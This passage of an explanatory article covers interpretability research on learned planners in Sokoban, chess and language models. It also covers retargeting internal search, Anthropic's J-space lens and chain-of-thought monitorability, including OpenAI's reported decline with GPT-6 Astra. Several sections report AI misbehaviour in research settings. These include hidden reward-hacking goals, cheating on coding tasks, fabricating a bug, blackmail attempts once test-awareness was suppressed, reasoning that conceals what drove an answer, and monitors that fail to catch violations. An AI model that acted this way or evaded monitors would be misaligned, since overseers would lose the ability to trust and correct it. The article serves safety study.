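| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
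| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing activations through it changes almost nothing. Without the editing test, researchers could easily have mistaken the information the probe detects for part of the plan.

In the two columns of edits, the average measures how often a box moved in the direction the researchers chose, while the best case counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. The average is therefore more useful to somebody who wants one specific change. Many of the failures came from edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end, which the network tended to resist. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and went back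 to that.

The researchers also used the probes to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers forced it to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned in training to give itself time to plan before making a move it couldn't undo.

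### How the paths grow

Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the network in 2025 and found they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59, which they call path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in one particular direction or one of a few.

They then erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recalculate those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%. Direct edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the box probe's best result. For the agent's own moves, direct edits worked in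 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the probe. The researchers' explanation is that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely accompany the plan.

They also traced how the network builds a path. Weights that respond to the picture of the board first activate squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then pass the activation to the neighbouring square in the channel's direction, so paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mostly when it can't go straight.

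Obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow. If two paths would push a box off the same square in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

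Together these weights hold part of a world model, since they encode which square each move leads to. Nobody designed this into the network, and its training was model-free. Researchers can also use this account to make predictions. For example, strengthening the path-growing weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

### Does the Sokoban network search?

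A plan that steers the agent doesn't have to come from search. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values that the network gave to competing plans and found none. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed on the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search explicitly.

In their 2025 paper, the researchers argue instead that the path activations themselves behave like values. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the path with the stronger activations. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer. But these values differ from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, yet the activations don't fall as a path gets longer. The network prefers short paths because they connect a box to its target first, and the researchers used this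 to make it take the longer of two paths.

The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but calling the network a "mesa-optimizer" goes somewhat beyond that evidence. The network picks a direction on each square where paths conflict. Nobody has shown that it predicts the outcomes of two complete plans and compares them.

The description is also incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four more copies of the network trained from different starting weights, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. But the Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, and its world is a grid that matches its channels. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

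### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero's policy network has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. It picks a move in a single pass, without the engine's coded tree search. Both networks keep separate activations for each square of the board.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses activation patching to test whether a chess network looks ahead. The researchers take a puzzle and alter the board slightly, such as by removing a pawn, so that the best move changes. They run the network on both boards, then copy the activations for one square from the altered board into the run on the original. If the network then gives the original board's best move a much lower probability, the activations for that square held information the network used to choose it.

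The square where the player's *next* piece would land, after the opponent's reply, was unexpectedly important. Patching it in the tenth layer had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, excluding those with an obvious role, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this single connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

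These figures come from puzzles chosen to elicit look-ahead. The researchers started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Most of these involve a sacrifice that the opponent captures, and the results were weaker on the rest. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's look-ahead varies strongly with the position. In some cases the network processed positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play.

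Leela may find the right line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* converts the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move had the highest probability at a middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

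The look-ahead also worked in the failed puzzles, where the future moves were present in the activations and patching them still had an effect. But 87.3% of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network's value output rated the position after the right move as better in 97% of cases. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. An observer reading only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in every failed puzzle.

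### Do language models plan their rhymes?

Couplets are a convenient test for planning because a language model writes one token at a time, but the second line has to end on a rhyme several tokens later. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known result in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit", meaning a pattern of activations that stands for the word, was already active before the model wrote that line. When the researchers edited this feature, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

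*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word has two effects. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also shapes the preceding text so that the word fits. This definition helps distinguish planning from cases such as counting 0, 2, 4, 6, where a probe could predict the model's later tokens even though counting needs no plan.

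They looked for both effects in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". To choose "an", the model must already represent the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest was right in over 80% of the cases that needed "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

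This is planning one word ahead, and the same models did little more on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words in the middle of the line didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models mostly began the second line with little planning and drew on the first line for the rhyme when they neared the end.

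In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of open models. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly beat probes on the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they did this in every layer.

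| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The other models kept relying on the last word. Their line-break activations also contained the rhyme, but the models apparently didn't use it there. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for that to matter much.

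The two 2026 studies agree about Qwen despite using different methods, but they agree less about the effect of model size. Hanna and Ameisen see planning grow gradually as models get larger, whereas Ma and Rui find that use of the line break appears suddenly in one model and is missing from another more than twice as large. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme at the line break in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but not in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and something in the Gemma models' design or training may also matter.

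Ma and Rui's test is also easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's definition. It shows that Gemma-3-27B settles on a rhyme early, but not that the model prepares the rest of the line to lead up to it. Of these rhyme experiments, only the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly showed both. But that plan was for a single line of verse, which is very different from a plan to carry out a task.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

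Experiments can show that a particular network has learned to predict its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent of a certain kind must have learned to do this, however its engineers trained it.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. The chance that an action leads to a given state must stay the same over time. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences. It must achieve every such goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate the probability *P* that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

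√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose the delivery robot slips on a wet cell 20% of the time and must choose between two goals before crossing it 100 times. It turns left first if it chooses to slip at most 10 times, and right if it chooses to slip more than 10 times. A competent robot turns right. If the threshold is 30 instead, it turns left. Its choice flips at a threshold near 20, which reveals the 20% slip rate.

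With a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.19 for 11-step goals and 0.06 for 101-step goals. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have a model.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error still fell at about the rate the formula predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

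The theorem is less helpful to somebody who wants to read the model. It recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices, without access to the weights, but does not show where or in what form the network stores the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. Their method estimates how the world really behaves, and this estimate would match the agent's own beliefs only if the agent acts almost optimally according to those beliefs.

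The theorem is weak on rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in 1,000, the maximum error for goals of 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the accident's probability. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and know nothing about the accident.

The assumption about goals also excludes many agents. A robot trained on a single reward may fail at every other task, so the theorem doesn't imply that it can tell the empty corridor from the one with the child. An agent that could reliably carry out either "go where the child is" or "go where nobody is" would have to be able to tell the two corridors apart.

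## Could reading and editing an internal planner replace a separate one?

An operator can't control how a capable agent uses its world model just by knowing that it has one. If researchers could find the search inside a trained network and give it a new goal, an end-to-end agent would offer much of the control that a modular one does. So far, they can read and alter parts of some networks' plans, but they can't reliably replace a network's goal.

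### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his version of this idea "Just Retarget the Search". It depends on the network having an internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as the user's intentions or corrigibility. It also depends on training having produced a mesa-optimizer with a general-purpose search, which Wentworth describes as a procedure that can accept any goal from a wide class. Researchers would find the concept and the search, then rewire the network so that the concept becomes the search's goal. This rewiring would play the same role as changing *w* in the delivery robot's planner.

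If retargeting a network's internal search worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, because people would directly set the goal the search pursues (the mesa-objective). They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth expects that researchers would have to express that target in the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He also expects that they would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system could develop. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

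### Is there a search to retarget?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubts that the systems people care about will contain such a search. He argues, as *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* does, that comparing plans uses computation inefficiently. A network might compare ten plans or a million, but most of the work would be coming up with good ones. Suppose the delivery robot's network proposes ten quick, dry routes and picks the best. If all ten cross fresh paint, changing only how the network picks won't keep the robot off the paint.

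Another commenter uses Stockfish, the chess program, as an example. Somebody could change the goal of its search from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible. But its methods for judging positions all concern winning, so they would no longer speed up the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The delivery robot that searched two steps ahead had a similar problem, because its value function still reflected the old *w*.

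Wentworth replies that a general search can produce its own heuristics by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful estimate for any destination. Such heuristics depend on the surroundings rather than the goal, so they would still work after retargeting. This answer works well for mazes, but it is less clear what easier problem would give a quick estimate of whether a plan serves a user's intentions.

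He accepts that specialised methods are faster on most tasks, but expects the most dangerous systems to be general. People are his example of general systems, since the same employee may have to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad and moderate online debates. Shah thinks it would be hard to retarget an adult's search even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thinks it would basically work, although the result would be quite unlike a normal human.

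Wentworth and Shah came closer to agreeing on how a search might be organised. If a search splits its task into smaller problems, Wentworth would change only the outermost goal and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training.

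Shah's other objection is that retargeting needs nearly complete interpretability, while other methods can benefit from partial tools. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. If one can show that certain neurons in its opponent are active, it may be able to warn the judge that the opponent is thinking about making a pathogen. The same limited tool wouldn't help anyone retarget a search. Wentworth agreed that this objection and the doubt about internal search are the main points in dispute.

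The target concept may also be too vague. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Its concept of "what the user wants" might work for ordinary requests without distinguishing what the user asked for from what the user would approve of later, and retargeting the search can't add that distinction. As the network learns more, it might separate the two, and the search could end up aimed at either.

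Wentworth answers that if either assumption fails, many rival proposals that rely on interpretability will work less well too, and that a system without a general search may not be very dangerous. The second point is only mildly reassuring, since an agent like the one in CoinRun can competently pursue the wrong goal whether or not it searches.

### Words a model hasn't written

The most detailed recent work on large models comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a Claude model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For each layer, their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates

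J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *h* is the list of activations at that layer and h_final the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change in *h* affects h_final at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts keeps the effects that hold generally. Norm rescales the activations, and W is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to write at some point.

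When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the list at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. For example, if the activations contain 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit changes them to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves everything else the same. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

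In 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step like this, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model named. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

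The method also found a planned rhyme. Given a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the list at the start of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The edit changed the earlier word "coming" as well as the rhyme, so the result meets both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, though it is a single example.

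### How much of the computation does this reach?

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can account for. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Their share of the model's computation could be higher, because a small signal can have a large effect, but nobody has measured it.

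In one test, the researchers represented each unstated intermediate step without using the lens, then split the representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping only the rest did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

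In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but the model could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

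The method therefore misses much of what a model does by routine. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

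Even where the method works, it gives a list of words without showing how they relate. "Client", "email" and "delete" could belong to a plan to email the client or to delete the client's email. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

### What operators can do with each kind of planner

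An operator of a fully readable modular agent can do all five things in the table. The other columns list the closest results on internal planners.

| Operation | Closest result on an internal planner | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | Future moves in Sokoban and chess; planned rhymes and reasoning steps in Claude | Good in Sokoban, partial elsewhere |
| Read the objective | Words linked to goals that researchers had trained into Claude models | Consistent in two test models, but only a hint of the goal |
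| Change the objective | Swapped strategies in a simple choice; further training that made Claude more honest | No general retargeting |
| Check a plan before acting | Warning words in Claude before it acts | Case studies, with no general error rate |
| Replace the world model | None | Not shown |

The Sokoban network usually replans once researchers stop editing its plan. A modular planner would do the same if somebody overwrote its route and then let it search again with the same objective. Editing a plan is therefore a poor substitute for editing the goal behind it.

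**Reading the objective.** Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25 words, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. In a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when a user asked for ordinary code.

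In both cases, the researchers knew about the hidden behaviour beforehand and could choose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge might not realise that "reward" pointed to a hidden goal. The words also don't show how the model would trade one aim against another, which the delivery robot's *w* specifies exactly.

In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that its last choice between A and B had made it happy or sad, then asked it to choose again. Swapping the activations for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice in both cases. The swap changed its strategy for one decision but left its objective of choosing well the same.

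The researchers changed behaviour more broadly through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. On a scale from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so the improvement depended on concepts that operators can read, but achieving it required retraining the model.

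**Checking a plan before acting.** When Claude Opus 4.6 could not find a bug in some code and turned to inserting one of its own, "panic" and "fake" appeared in the list. A monitor might have stopped it there, but it would be hard to decide which words should trigger an alarm. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Words including "leverage" and part of "blackmail" appeared as it read, but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Any alarm triggered by those words would have been a false one.

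"Fake" and "fictional" were also in the list, which suggests that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed such concepts, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Editing was valuable here because it exposed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed, but it still doesn't give operators a complete plan to run through a separate checker before the agent acts.

Some of the Sokoban network's knowledge of where moves lead is in the same weights that build its paths, so an engineer could not easily replace this world model without disturbing the path-building. The France and China swap changes which country the model reasons about but not what it has learned about either country, so it doesn't replace a world model either.

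### Training networks to be readable

Engineers could make these operations easier by training the network so that people can find things in it. In gradient routing, engineers label some of the training data and let it change only a chosen part of the network. If everything the delivery robot learns from wet floors goes into one block of weights, operators know where to look and can switch the block off to see what it does. The restriction can reduce performance because other parts of the network learn less from that data. Someone must also know in advance which data matters, so the method helps little against a goal that nobody anticipated.

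Another method is to force most of a network's weights to zero, so that each unit has few connections and people can trace a computation more easily. But a sparse network needs far more computing power to match an ordinary one's performance, and researchers have mostly tried the method on small models.

A third possibility is to train the network to answer questions about its surroundings. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) gave an agent separate output modules for choosing actions, predicting which cells it can reach, finding paths and comparing goals, all built on the same underlying network. The table shows results from small grid worlds. The reachability score is the number of cells in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in either set.

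| Training | Reachability score | Average error in distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
| Answering questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.82 |

Training for both reduced the reward by about 8% and made the answers much more accurate. That loss is modest if the result carries over to harder tasks, but the training used correct answers calculated from the exact rules of each world. Engineers who have those rules could give them to an ordinary planner instead, although the trained network answers faster.

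The agent trained only on questions identified almost exactly which cells it could reach but earned little reward. Zakershahrak concludes that answering questions and choosing actions need different representations. A simpler explanation is that this agent never learned from rewards. Either way, a correct answer from one module doesn't show that the module choosing the actions uses the same information. To test whether it does, researchers would have to edit the shared network so that a reachable door appears to be blocked, then see whether the agent changes its route as well as its answer.

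## Is a language model's written reasoning a plan that people can inspect?

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before it answers or acts. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, without decoding the model's activations. It often contains a recognisable plan, with several options, predictions about each and a choice between them.

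Suppose such a model controls the delivery robot and writes, "The short route crosses a wet cell, where I might slip. The dry route takes two more steps. I'll go the dry way." An operator can see why the robot is about to take the longer route, and can stop it if the reason is bad. But one trained network listed the routes, judged them and will act on the result, and no number in the text or the program corresponds to *w*. If the operator deleted the remark about slipping, the network might choose the short route, or it might reach the same conclusion in different words. A reasoning model falls between the two designs because part of its plan is outside the network, but whatever produces the plan and acts on it is inside.

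### Faithful or monitorable

A chain of thought is faithful if it includes everything that caused the model's answer or action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict what they need to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving a user. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability in roughly this way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), counting a system's actions and outputs as evidence too.

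A text can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose the robot is about to cross fresh paint because a note from the warehouse manager praised fast deliveries. It writes, "The paint is probably dry enough, and this way is quicker." The text isn't faithful because it leaves out the note, but it mentions the paint, so a monitor could still stop the robot. If the text mentioned the note but not the paint, it would include a true cause but be useless as a warning. Monitorability usually matters more for preventing harm, while faithfulness matters more to an engineer who wants to find out why the robot made the choice and correct it.

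### Hints that models used but didn't mention

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of faithfulness in April 2025. They gave two models test questions along with hints about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint changed what the model answered:

share mentioned = (cases where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, when hints changed a model's answers, its written reasoning mentioned them an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

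In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints. This result is more worrying for safety because a monitor looking for signs of cheating would have found an ordinary-looking argument.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a model's written reasoning unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. They told small open models that "A Stanford professor" favoured an option the model hadn't originally chosen, and studied the cases where the model switched to it. The hint may have worked by changing the written steps. For instance, a model told that the professor favours copper might list the properties of copper that fit the question, then answer "copper".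 Those steps may have led to the answer even though they don't mention the professor. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint still counted as faithful by other measures.

The 25% figure therefore probably understates how often the written steps lead to the answer. It still fairly measures how often a reader would learn about the hint, which an operator needs to know if the hint came from an attacker.

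How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, across 445 logic puzzles. Omissions also occur when researchers haven't planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified biased answers to naturally worded questions without disclosing the bias, and used plainly illogical steps when solving problems. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but still did it.

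### What a monitor can catch

The argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the model needs the text to solve hard enough tasks. A network can do only so much computation before it produces the next token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) builds on this argument and proposes scoring the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer).

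In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and other organisations jointly called a language model's written reasoning a new opportunity for safety, because people can search it for an intent to misbehave (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They accepted that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommended monitoring the reasoning alongside other methods. They also warned that the opportunity may be fragile, so developers should consider how their training and design choices affect it.

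OpenAI published a set of measurements that December. A second model reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on two rates, which multiply to give

g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make reasoning much harder to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only actions.

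Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations, though. AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of simulated security work in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of records. One possibility is that plausible justifications in the reasoning led the monitor to accept actions it would otherwise have flagged. A critic that approves plans because they sound confident would fail in the same way. AISI also points to the risk that models from the same family have similar blind spots.

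### Rewards applied to the reasoning

Training can make the text less informative without improving the behaviour. Suppose an automated grader gives a lower score whenever the robot's reasoning contains something like "nobody will check the paint". Training then makes that sentence less probable, but it may not make the robot less likely to cross the paint.

OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from its automated graders, which score only the model's actions and answers. But it disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the outside reviewer Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Even when the reasoning is hidden, grading can still affect it indirectly, because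 the same weights produce both the reasoning and the graded answer.

Rewards on the reasoning can also work in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

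H is uncertainty in bits. If the robot is equally likely to go left or right, H(output) is 1. A text scores 1 bit if it always reveals the direction, because it removes all the uncertainty, and 0 if it reads the same either way. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. This is promising, but it is easier to show that a method restores monitorability in deliberately degraded test models than to show that it keeps a leading model monitorable as its abilities grow.

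### Shorter reasoning

Every token of reasoning takes computing time, so developers have a reason to reward models for reaching the answer in fewer tokens. If a training score gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.001 per token, a correct 200-token solution would score 0.3 higher than a correct 500-token one, regardless of what a monitor could have learned from the extra 300 tokens.

OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax."

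GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote almost none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These changes explain most of the fall in monitorability between the two models. In several tests where both models had written a lot, the gap in monitorability largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

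The gap didn't close everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra was more open about the opinion in its final answers than Sol was. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the opinion's influence, which is a good reason to let monitors see everything, including the final answers.

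### Reasoning in activations

A model can also reason without text by computing more between one token and the next. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in a single step its depth. In a standard language model, information passes through each layer once to produce each token. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model sends information back through some of its layers before it writes anything. Researchers call the unreadable intermediate results "neuralese".

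Suppose a problem takes 240 calculations that have to happen in order, and each layer can do one. A network with 100 layers needs three passes, so it has to write down at least two intermediate results. If it runs its layers twice per pass, it has to write down only one, and if it runs them three times, it can answer without writing any. Real layers don't divide work so neatly, but the example shows how extra depth weakens the argument that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard tasks.

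Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI used looping in part of Astra. Some critics he interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

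Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping just reuses layers, which makes it less exotic than some of the coverage suggested. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so it behaves somewhat like a 44-layer network. An ordinary network with more layers could also do more without writing out its reasoning, so total depth is a better measure to watch than the number of loops. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops. Huginn, a research model, was trained with up to 32 and could run with 64, so developers could use many more.

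Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models. In one independent test that Understanding AI cites, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. The test doesn't separate the effect of looping from that of a generally better model.

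### What OpenAI says about the decline

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It gave particular attention to controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had published a finding titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The figures below are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

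| Model | Instructions about the reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

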